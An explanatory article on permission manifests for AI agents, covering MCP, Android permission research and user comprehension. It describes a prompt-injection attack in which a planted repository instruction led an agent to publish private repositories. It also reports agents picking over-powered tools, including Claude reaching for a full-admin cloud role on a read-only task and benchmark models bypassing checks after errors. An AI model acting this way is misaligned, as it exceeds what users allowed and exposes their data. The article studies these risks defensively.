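# Can permission manifests constrain AI agents that have hundreds of tools?

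## What a permission manifest is and what it must achieve

A permission manifest is a machine-readable list that ships with an app, a browser extension or a tool server and names the capabilities the software requests, such as access to the camera, the contact list or the contents of every web page. Android has used manifests since its launch in 2008, and browser extensions have a similar file. Because developers must declare these capabilities in advance, someone else has the chance to refuse them. The operating system or browser can also check what the software does against the list while the software runs.

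Developers now apply the idea to AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "agent" in the usual sense of a system that connects a large language model to ordinary software so that the model can call external tools. A phone app's permission list often fits on a screen or two, but an agent's can run to hundreds of entries. People disagree about whether anyone can approve such a list sensibly and whether approving it stops the agent from doing anything.

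### An assistant with three accounts

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and asks it to find the contract Dana emailed last week, save it to the shared folder and tell the team. The assistant's language model only produces text, but it can name an operation and fill in the details, and the program around it then carries the operation out. Each such operation is a tool. Searching mail, uploading a file and posting to a channel are all tools. The same list includes a tool for deleting files, although this request doesn't need it.

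The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for finding and calling tools. Developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month when the current version came out in July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page describes three kinds of program. The host is the application the user sees; it holds the conversation and handles consent. Servers offer the tools, so the example has one each for Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Clients are small connectors inside the host, and each talks to exactly one server. No server can read the whole conversation or look into another server, so the host is the only place where information from all three accounts comes together.

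A client sends a server the message `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition of each tool, which contains a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments and optional labels. The model reads these definitions and picks a tool. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next step. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model picks which ones to call.

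An agent's tool catalogue is all the tools it can reach at a given time, across every connected service. If each server in the example offered thirty tools, the catalogue would contain ninety, even before the user connected a calendar or a code repository. The catalogue may also change over time as servers add or remove tools.

An agent is also less predictable than an app. A reviewer can read an app's code before release and trace what it might do. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out that nobody can determine an agent's sequence of tool calls beforehand, because it depends on the task and on the data the agent meets along the way. They think this flexibility is what makes agents useful, since an agent that hits an error should try another route. The same flexibility allows prompt injection, where an agent mistakes text in an email or web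 page for an instruction and follows it. The person who connects the three accounts is usually a user, whereas before MCP, Errico and colleagues note, it would have been an engineer who had read the specifications.

### From declaration to check

An Android app declares each permission it requests in a manifest file. The excerpt from WhatsApp's manifest in Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur (2026), *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, has one line each for the phone's state, the camera and the internet. Android grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation, after the app store has listed them. Riskier ones, such as the microphone, need a runtime prompt, a request for approval that appears when the software is about to act.

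Android's *Request runtime permissions* guide describes how a messaging app gets access to the microphone. The app declares the permission in its manifest but does not request it until the user presses the button for an audio message. The app then checks whether it already holds the permission. If it does not, it asks the system to display a dialog, whose wording the developer cannot change. The dialog shows which permission the app is requesting but not why. The user allows or denies the request, the system returns the answer to the app, and the app must check for the permission again every time it performs the operation.

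That last check is mostly a courtesy by the developer, because Android itself enforces the permissions. Android's *App security* page explains that an app typically gets a security exception if it tries to use a protected feature missing from its manifest, and that Android places these checks at the lowest possible level to prevent apps from bypassing them.

The assistant's permission to delete files in Dropbox is declared in the server's tool list, as an entry for a tool called, say, `delete_file`. An Android manifest lists the access an app requests from the phone, whereas a tool list sets out what the server offers to the agent. An MCP tool definition has no field for the files or network addresses that the server's own code will access, though a research system named AgentBound adds a manifest for declaring them.

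The user grants the permission at two points. The user first signs in when connecting Dropbox and approves a level of access to the account. Later, when the model first picks `delete_file`, the host may show a prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice as "Allow Once" or "Always Allow".

When the call runs, the host can check it against the user's stored answer, the server against the credential it received, and Dropbox against the access the user approved at sign-in. Only the host has any information about what the user wanted, but its check is the one that MCP leaves to the discretion of the host's developer. The specification's overview, in the draft that preceded the July release, says that Model Context Protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It also says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before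 invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and by the document's own convention requirement words are binding only in capitals. The current page on tools uses a capitalized but weaker word, saying that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a call.

Another difference is what the grant covers. Li and colleagues describe a case where a user lets an agent email a product brochure and picks "Always Allow". The host ties that answer to the tool's name and ignores the arguments, so the grant covers every later email, whatever its recipient or attachments. Android's grants are similarly broad, since permission to use the camera covers every later photograph. But an Android app's code stays the same until its next update, while an agent's next action may depend on an email that arrived a minute ago.

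### Four things that go by one name

Writers on the subject use "permission" to mean at least four things, and their arguments about whether permissions work often depend on which one they mean.

| | Who supplies it | In the example | What happens when software goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer | `delete_file` in the Dropbox server's tool list | A call to an unlisted tool returns an error |
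| Grant | The user or an administrator | "Always Allow" for `delete_file` | The host blocks the call, if its developers built it to |
| Scope | The service that holds the data | Access to read files in Dropbox but not change them | Dropbox refuses the request |
| Self-description | The server's author | A label marking a tool as read-only | Nothing, unless the host acts on the label |

A scope is a named bundle of operations that a service lets an outside program use. The term comes from OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in and allow access" pages. Some services arrange scopes in hierarchies, with a broad scope containing several narrow ones. Model Context Protocol (2025) builds its authorization on OAuth 2.1. The party holding the data enforces the scopes, so if the user never approved write access to Dropbox, a careless host or a misled model cannot write there. A server may also leave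 out of its tool list any tool that the user's scopes do not permit, so refusing a scope at sign-in can shorten the list. Permissions can also grow during long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation observes that an agent may need additional privileges as new information comes in, and under the July specification a client that asks for more scopes should keep those it requested before.

Self-descriptions are the weakest of the four and the easiest to mistake for something stronger. MCP's self-descriptions, which it calls hints, indicate whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with an open world of outside parties. By default, a host should assume that a tool without hints can modify things, destroy them and reach outside parties. But many servers omit the hints, and hosts differ in how strictly they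 follow the defaults, according to a March post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project.

When the project was designing the annotations, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use one it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the project called them all hints. The current specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. According to the March post, hints "aren't enforcement", and anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine. A Model Context Protocol interest group is now considering six proposals to change the annotations.

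Even an accurate label on one tool cannot describe the risk of combining that tool with others. Searching email is fairly safe in a session where nothing can send data out, but much less safe when the agent also has a tool that posts to Slack.

### What the manifest is for

Engineers judge permission manifests by the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is the sixth of eight design principles for software that guards data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. A program that holds more permissions than its code or task needs violates the principle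 and is called over-privileged.

Their eighth principle is psychological acceptability. The interface must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly, and it should match their idea of what they want to protect. They warned that a user who has to translate that idea into a very different language will make errors. The assistant's user has to do this, because they think "it may file contracts for me" while the host's settings are written in terms of `upload_file` and `delete_file`.

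Two more of the eight principles apply directly to agents. Fail-safe defaults means that access is denied unless there is a reason to grant it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be suspicious of any proposal to save time by remembering an earlier answer. "Always Allow" reuses an earlier answer to spare the user repeated prompts. Their glossary also includes a precursor of the runtime prompt, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which allows for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

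They offered the principles as warnings and did not claim that a designer could satisfy all of them at once. With a large tool catalogue, the sixth and the eighth conflict. Least privilege favours many small permissions, so that permission to file a contract does not include permission to delete it, while acceptability favours few enough for a person to remember. Least privilege is also harder to apply to the assistant than to a program with a fixed function. Someone can work out the minimum privileges for such a program once, but the assistant gets a new job with every request.

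This tension gives two tests for a manifest, legibility on one side and effectiveness on the other. Legibility is whether the person who must approve a grant notices it and understands what it allows. Effectiveness is whether granting or refusing permission changes what the software ends up doing. A manifest can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a user may understand a prompt about Dropbox and refuse access, but the agent may then get the same document from an old Gmail attachment. A scope that the user never noticed may still block a deletion.

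The first test leaves open who must read the manifest. Android's stated goals and MCP's guidance both focus on the user, and MCP's overview says users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it. But *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, first posted in 2019, describes Android as a system of multi-party consent, in which an action is blocked by default and goes ahead only if all the parties involved agree. Those parties include developers and employers as well as users. In a company, an administrator may approve a server for thousands of colleagues who never see its list. A reviewer at an app store can reject an app whose requests do not fit its purpose. Android's security page also expresses the hope that sophisticated users will question odd requests in public reviews, where everyone else can see their questions.

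Software can also read a manifest. Solanki and colleagues describe research that maps Android's permissions to the programming calls they protect, which lets malware detectors compare what an app requests with what its code can do. The July version of MCP puts the name of the called tool in the header of each web request, so that a gateway (a checkpoint between a company's agents and outside servers) can authorise or refuse the call without opening the message. For software to use a manifest entry, the entry must be precise enough to match against a call, whether or not its description is clear.

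### The case against, and the chief reply

The sceptical argument starts from the record of phones and browser extensions and runs as follows.

1. Those who write permission requests ask for too much. A developer who requests too little ships a broken feature and hears about it; one who requests too much may never hear a word. An Android app also inherits the permission requirements of every library its developer includes.
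2. Those who read the requests take in little of them.
3. Grouping shortens the list by hiding detail. Android puts related permissions behind a single prompt to reduce the number of dialogs, and permissions can move between groups without notice.
4. Prompts at the moment of use wear out with repetition. Android's security page warns that people who see too many start to answer "OK" to any dialog.
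5. Agents with hundreds of tools share these conditions or worsen them.

Therefore grants that people approve tool by tool cannot be the main constraint on what such an agent does.

Even if the conclusion is true, these grants may still be worth having as one safeguard among several. The first four premises are claims about human behaviour that researchers have measured on phones and in browsers. The fifth applies these findings to agents and needs its own evidence, because people might behave differently with agents than with phones, and a language model might help them read the manifest.

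The main reply is that software can enforce a manifest even if no user reads it. Android throws a security exception when an app lacks a required permission, whether or not anyone looked at the permission list. Dropbox refuses a write request outside the approved scope without involving the user. A gateway can limit an agent to five of three hundred tools without prompting anyone. If manifests work this way, it matters much less that users ignore permission lists and tire of prompts, and permissions don't need to be grouped to keep the list short.

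The first premise still holds despite the reply, because a program that faithfully enforces an over-broad list allows everything on it. Someone or something still has to decide what belongs on the list. Michael and Roesner separate three jobs in an agent permission system: specifying what the user wants, deriving exact rules from it, and enforcing those rules when the agent acts. The reply addresses only the third. Of the 21 research systems in their survey, twelve enforce their rules deterministically, three of them by asking the user to decide. None of the 21 fully combines deterministic enforcement with little effort for the user and a formally grounded way of writing the rules.

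## Over-privilege: granting more than is needed

A developer can declare more permissions than an app's code uses, or more than its task requires. For example, a torch app that declares access to the user's contacts may never read them, so the code doesn't use the permission. Or the app may read the contacts and send them to an advertiser, in which case the code uses the permission but lighting a room doesn't require it.

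Researchers have mostly compared the permissions software is granted with those its code uses, because a computer can make that comparison, whereas a person has to judge which permissions a task needs. This shortcut is reasonable for an app because an audit's result holds until the next update.

The shortcut works badly for a general agent. The assistant with access to Gmail, Slack and Dropbox can call any tool in its catalogue, since its model only has to output the tool's name, so no tool is unused in the way the torch app's permission is. An audit that compares grants with code would not flag `delete_file`, although the request to file Dana's contract never needed it.

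### Unused permissions on phones and in browsers

To find an unused permission, an auditor must know which permission each operation requires, and in 2011 Google had documented few of these requirements for Android. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, investigated them by experiment. They modified a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then tested 85% of its methods, the functions that an app can call. The tests found that 1,259 methods require permissions. Android's documentation gave requirements for only 78, and the tests contradicted six of those.

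Felt and colleagues then used this map to build a tool called Stowaway. It disassembles a compiled app, lists the Android methods the app calls, and looks up the permissions those methods require. These permissions form a set U, the most the app could use. If the set M of permissions in the manifest contains any that are not in U, the app is over-privileged.

Felt and colleagues had 940 apps, downloaded in October 2010. They checked Stowaway's output by hand for 40 of these. It flagged 18 as over-privileged, and 17 of them were. For another 795 apps, whose calls Stowaway could trace completely, it flagged 32.7%, or about 30% after allowing for false alarms. Stowaway could not fully trace the remaining 105 apps, because they chose some of their methods while running, and it flagged 53% of them. Felt and colleagues suspected that this figure included both real over-privilege and extra false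 alarms.

The excess was usually small. Of the over-privileged apps among the 795, 56% had a single unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that developers were trying to request the right amount and getting it wrong, and the mistakes they found mostly fit that reading:

- Developers confused similar names. They often requested `ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE` and `ACCESS_WIFI_STATE` as a pair when the app needed only one.
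- They requested permissions for work that another app did for them. Of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture, and that app already had the permission.
- They copied bad advice. For one Wi-Fi event, the third-highest Google result wrongly stated that an app needed a permission to receive it.
- They left things in, such as a permission for faking the phone's location during testing, or permissions that Android had retired in 2008.

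Some developers may also have deliberately requested permissions before they needed them, because Android did not automatically update an app whose new version requested more. Felt and colleagues credit this point to *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011).

The one-third figure is now fifteen years old. It does not cover cases like the torch app that uploads contacts, which Stowaway would not flag because the app's code uses the permission. Stowaway would also miss a permission used only by unreachable code, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher even by Stowaway's own definition.

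In *Analysis of insecure configurations in Chrome Web Store extensions*, Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025) audited 287 browser extensions and found that many also had excessive permissions or unnecessary access to sensitive data. They considered whether each extension's function justified its access, so their audit comes closer to judging what the task requires than Stowaway's comparison of two lists.

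In business computing the excess looks much larger. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test code automatically, were over-privileged. They also cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that holders used 1% of their permissions. They think the excess persists because people mostly never use the extra permissions, so it causes no errors and nobody has a reason to look for it.

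### Getting developers to request less

In August 2017 Google began warning Android developers about unusual permission requests. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works. For each app, an algorithm finds 150 to 200 others that do much the same thing, using the apps' descriptions and data on which apps people browse together. If fewer than 1% of these peers request a given permission, the developer sees a warning in the Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps. Google raised the threshold to 3% in September 2018. The warning includes a note that users prefer apps with fewer permissions, but the developer decides whether to keep the request.

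By February 2019 Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of those apps had dropped at least one permission. *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (Peddinti, Taft and colleagues, 2020), a blog post for developers, reported this as "nearly 60%" but did not mention a comparison group. The research paper includes one, which makes the result much less striking. About 12,000 other apps had equally unusual requests, but their developers did not receive the testing report that contained the warning. Of those apps, 45% dropped permissions anyway.

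So the warning seems to account for about 14 of the 59 percentage points. Even that is uncertain, since Google did not assign developers to the groups at random, and those who submit their apps for testing may already be more careful. Developers also removed only 20% of the permissions that the warnings named, ranging from 7% for the camera to 65% for the permission to list the accounts on the phone. Most of the permissions they removed were ones the warnings had not named. The warned apps lost an average of 2.7 permissions each, against 1.7 in the comparison group. The warning seems to have worked mainly as a reminder to reread the whole list of permissions.

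Peddinti and colleagues also hoped to remind developers that an app's manifest need not request every permission listed by the libraries of ready-made code that the app includes.

Comparing an app with its peers cannot catch an unneeded permission that the peers also request. If 5% of similar apps request a permission that none of them needs, the method gives no warning. General assistants would be a hard case because each requests broad access to mail, files and calendars, so none would stand out. The method might work better for single-purpose tool servers, which have many near-copies.

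In October 2018, Google also announced limits on which Play Store apps could request access to text messages and call logs. Peddinti and colleagues list these limits as a separate part of Google's strategy and do not measure their effect. A store rule binds even developers who would ignore a warning, but the store's operator must be able to specify in advance which kinds of app have a good reason to read text messages. The developer of an assistant that handles any kind of request could claim a good reason for almost any permission.

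### Connectors that request more than their tools use

The older measure still fits one part of an agent, the connector, which is a ready-made link between an assistant and an outside service such as Gmail. A connector offers a fixed set of tools and requests a fixed set of scopes when the user signs in. If the scopes allow operations that none of the tools perform, the connector is over-privileged in the same sense as an Android app.

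Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, audited the connectors of ChatGPT and Claude in this way. They noted which scopes each connector requested and which actions it offered, and had a solver find the smallest set of scopes that would cover those actions. The over-privilege ratio expresses the difference:

over-privilege ratio = operations allowed ÷ operations needed

A ratio of 1 means that nothing is granted in excess. Zhu and colleagues used the ratio to score language models that had to choose permissions, but their audit also has the numbers needed to compute it for connectors. For example, the ratio for Gmail in ChatGPT is 50 ÷ 32, or 1.56.

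| Connector | Operations allowed | Operations needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 | 1.56 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 2.40 |
| ChatGPT: Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 | 2.46 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 1.76 |
| Claude: Gmail | 32 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Claude: Google Calendar | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Claude: Google Drive | 45 | 27 | 1.67 |
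| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 | 1.10 |

Six of the nine connectors had more permissions than they needed. The table here lists Google Drive where the audit's table lists "Google Storage", because the paper's discussion of the audit is about Drive. Elsewhere in the paper, Google Storage is a separate service. The figures date from December 2025, and OpenAI or Anthropic can change what a connector requests at any time.

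The ratio counts every operation equally, which hides the most important difference between these connectors. Dropbox in ChatGPT has a higher ratio than Gmail, but Zhu and colleagues describe its surplus as access to information about sharing and collaborators, which is a privacy problem. Gmail's surplus included permission to modify and delete email, although the connector offered users only reading. Users who connected Gmail so that ChatGPT could look things up had also given it the means to delete what it found, and they could not have learned this from the tool list.

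"Needed" is again defined generously. It includes every operation that comes with the smallest sufficient scopes, even some that the tools may never use, because services grant permissions in bundles. It also covers what is needed for everything the connector can do, and a user with one request needs far less.

### A different job with every request

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give an example of how much less access a task can need than an agent is granted. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through an access token, a password-like credential for programs, that covers all of the user's repositories. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two tools, both read-only. The assistant therefore has about 20 times as many tools as it needs, and this ratio doesn't count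 the token's access to every other repository.

The user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. A lasting grant has to cover all these requests, so it is too wide for any one of them, even though nobody made the kind of mistake Felt and colleagues found. Suppose an assistant gets ten kinds of request in a week, and each kind needs three tools that the others don't. The smallest lasting grant contains thirty tools. Every tool is useful at some point in the week, but the ratio of granted to needed tools is 10 for each request.

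Excess permissions matter most when someone else takes control of the agent. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading the one public repository would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented the agent from fixing the build.

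A narrower grant therefore interrupts the user more often, while a wider one exposes more. An Android app can avoid this trade-off with a correct manifest, but no lasting list of permissions would let a general agent avoid it.

### Users who write their own rules

Users of coding agents often settle the trade-off themselves in favour of fewer interruptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does much of its work by running commands in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. By default, it used to prompt the user before running a command that might change something. Users who tired of these prompts could write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without one.

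Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic treats a rule that allows every Python command as essentially equivalent to one that allows everything, because a line of Python can delete a folder or upload a file just as a shell command can.

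It isn't quite clear what the 5% and the 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, they add up to 48%, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule granted access to the whole shell. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about half of those people did so, or roughly a quarter of all users. Either way, very broad rules are common, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

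These users are mostly programmers, who should know what Python can do, so ignorance probably explains less of this than it does with the Android developers. A narrow rule is also of little use in the shell, because almost every command differs slightly from the last and a rule that names one exact command will seldom match again. And users were already approving 97% of the prompts, so they may not have felt they were giving anything up by adding a rule that eliminated them.

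Anthropic published the figures to support its switch to an automated reviewer that checks each action in place of the user, so it has an interest in showing that the old arrangement had failed. However, the switch is some evidence that Anthropic believes its numbers. The new mode keeps a user's narrower allow-rules but ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands bypass the reviewer.

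### Agents that pick the stronger tool

Over-wide grants do harm mainly when agents use the surplus permissions, which they sometimes do. In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer stopped it.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make this sort of choice. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with one task, three ordinary tools and three tools that are more powerful than the task requires, for example because they need administrator rights or skip an approval step. In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, which notifies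 people and keeps a log. One of the more powerful tools bypasses the checks and writes directly to the employee database.

In each scenario, any of the six tools can do the job alone, so an agent never has a good reason to start with a powerful one. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that each tool was sufficient. Yang and colleagues call a choice of tool *t* over-privileged if some other tool *t′* is sufficient for the task, has a lower privilege level, and has not yet been ruled out. In practice, they count a tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it.

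The benchmark also tests persistence by having the ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns in which it can try again, switch to another ordinary tool, choose a powerful one or stop.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models were more likely to skip a safety check or take on administrator rights than to act on more people or records than the task involved. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, made an over-privileged choice in 45.7% of the scenarios about skipping checks and 13.1% of the scenarios about acting on too many people or records.

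Errors prompted most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. It turned to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. Here agents end up at the database because they readily try another route after an error.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* With no special instructions, the rates ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most of the large models stayed close to their earlier rates, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. In the new runs, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. The benchmark's rates evidently depend on how the tester runs the model as well as on the model itself.

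The rerun also revealed a weakness in the measure. After an agent has tried each ordinary tool once, the benchmark stops counting the use of a powerful tool as over-privileged, even though any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18.0% by the official measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7.9%, partly because it tended to stop and report the errors, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

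Parkinson and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would choose better if they could see how powerful each tool was. They added a label to every tool description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In other runs they gave the model an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level first, or they gave it both. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

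| | Powerful tool too early | Powerful tool at any point | Task done without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the official rate but changed little else. The model tried all the ordinary tools first, then still used the powerful one. The instruction had a larger effect, probably because it told the model to retry, and combining it with the labels had the largest effect. In every condition, though, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks without using a powerful tool.

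The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with notes of the same form about response times, no model improved and two got worse. In a smaller test on two models, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were scrambled. These results are mildly encouraging for MCP's hints, but the labels in the experiment were not written to mislead, whereas a server's author may want the agent to choose their own tool.

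Ordinary safety training does not seem to help. Yang and colleagues used an existing method to train two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only slightly in one, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose in the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because changing an employee's manager is not harmful, so a model trained to spot harmful requests would not flag it. Training aimed at the choice of tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27%.

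All these scenarios are simulations with six interchangeable tools, whereas a real catalogue may have several hundred that partly overlap. The models are also no longer the newest. Neither study tested Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic compared in an August announcement. The low rates for the stronger models suggest that the problem may shrink as models improve. However, Claude's attempt to take full control of a cloud account to read some bills happened during real work at Anthropic.

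## Attention and comprehension: what people take in

A permission request can inform a decision only if the user notices it, understands what it allows, and judges whether that access suits the purpose. Suppose an assistant is filing Dana's contract, and the host asks whether it may use `delete_file` in Dropbox. The user may click "Allow Once" without reading the prompt. They may read it but assume that it covers only files the assistant created. Or they may understand it but not realise that filing the contract involves no deleting.

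In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues took a similar sequence of steps from research on warnings and noted that a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. They then measured how far Android users got through it.

### Who looked at the list

Until 2015, Android showed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In September 2011, Felt and colleagues recruited 308 Android users through in-app advertisements and asked what they had looked at before their last download; 17.5% said they had looked at permissions.

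People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so the next month the researchers watched 25 users install a coupon app on their own phones in a coffee shop. They introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. One participant had never installed an app unaided. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it, including two who had taken the page for legal terms of use.

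Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) had a more encouraging result in *A Conundrum of Permissions*. Many of the 20 users they interviewed in Pittsburgh and Seattle reported reading or at least skimming the list fairly regularly. The two results are compatible if people look only sometimes. In an email to a web standards mailing list, Felt (2012) said that about 18% of people look during any given installation and about 60% look occasionally.

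### What readers thought it meant

Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission would let an app do. Only 8 of 302 people, or 2.6%, got all three right.

That figure understates what users understood. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, and on average people managed this for 21% of the questions. Someone with a 21% chance on each question would get all three right less than 1% of the time (0.21³ ≈ 0.009). However, 53% of the answers contained at least one right option. The researchers themselves were initially wrong about the camera question, and discovered only later that any app could view and edit the photo library without a permission.

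Still, nobody could call the results good. In the coffee shop, participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, and on average they described 39% of them correctly. Kelley and colleagues asked their interviewees to explain ten permissions as if to a less technical friend, and none of the 20 understood them all. These are some of the misreadings from the two studies:

| Heading and label on the screen | What it allowed | What some users thought |
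|---|---|---|
| Services that cost you money: directly call phone numbers | Placing calls | Charging purchases to a credit card |
| Phone calls: read phone state and identity | Reading the phone's number and unique ID | Listening to calls |
| Your personal information: read contact data | Reading the contact list | Reading the user's passwords |
| Storage: modify/delete SD card contents | Changing files on the memory card | The card is nearly full |

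Many of these errors came from the headings, which Android displayed in much larger type than the labels. In the coffee-shop study, the headings could explain all but three of the descriptions that overstated a permission's scope.

Users also struggled to work out what an app could *not* do. Felt and colleagues asked the 25 participants whether the app in front of them could send text messages, and only nine answered correctly. Twenty-one of the apps lacked the necessary permission, but eleven people using those apps thought the apps could send texts, often because of another permission about phone calls or the network. One of the eleven, who had a little experience developing Android apps, didn't know whether texting had its own permission. To tell what a permission doesn't cover, a user has to know which others exist, and Android had 134 permissions.

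Users did little better at the last step, judging whether the access suits the app. Kelley and colleagues report that participants kept asking the interviewer why apps needed the access they requested. All 20 also believed or hoped that Android's operators screened apps before admitting them to the market, which at the time they did not. Users who think someone has already checked an app have little reason to check it themselves. Attitudes may have changed since, as most of the app users in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) regarded granting a permission as their own responsibility.

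Five of the 25 people in the coffee shop knew about the permissions and described at least 70% of them correctly, and two of those five had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues thought such users might protect everyone else by writing reviews. Six of the 25 had already learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

### Whether clearer wording helps

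People may have misunderstood the permissions simply because Google designed the screen badly. In her email, Felt called poor comprehension "a separate problem pertaining to the presentation", and her team recommended warnings that name risks instead of resources. For instance, "Full Internet access" could become "use your data plan".

*Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh, 2013) tested Privacy Facts, a short checklist of eight types of information, placed on the app's page between the description and the reviews. Android showed its own list only after the user pressed the download button. In an online experiment, 366 people chose between two apps in each of six categories, and one app in each pair requested fewer permissions. Participants saw either the checklist, Android's usual list, or Android's wording moved onto the app's page. The table gives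 the share who chose the app with fewer permissions.

| Category | Android's list | Same wording, on the app's page | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Nutrition | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Document scanning | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Music, against a famous brand | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracking, with unequal ratings | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| Average of the six | 42% | 47% | 52% |

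On average, the checklist shifted choices by about ten percentage points, and roughly half of that came from its position alone. It had the most effect when the two apps were otherwise similar. A famous brand or a better star rating outweighed it, and for document scanning apps the result was reversed. Presentation was therefore partly responsible, but even with the checklist, participants chose the app that requested more access about half the time. Some said that ratings and usefulness mattered more to them than privacy, so clearer wording would not have changed their choices.

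In 2015, Google replaced the list with prompts at the moment of use. Comprehension stayed low. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed people the permission dialogs of Android and iOS and asked which actions each would allow. Only 6.1% correctly inferred everything the permissions covered. The questions differed from those of 2011, so the two percentages can't be compared to measure progress. When Shen and colleagues offered users extra facts about an app, the most helpful was whether the app used its access in the background, and the least helpful was how many other people had granted that access.

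### A warning on almost every app

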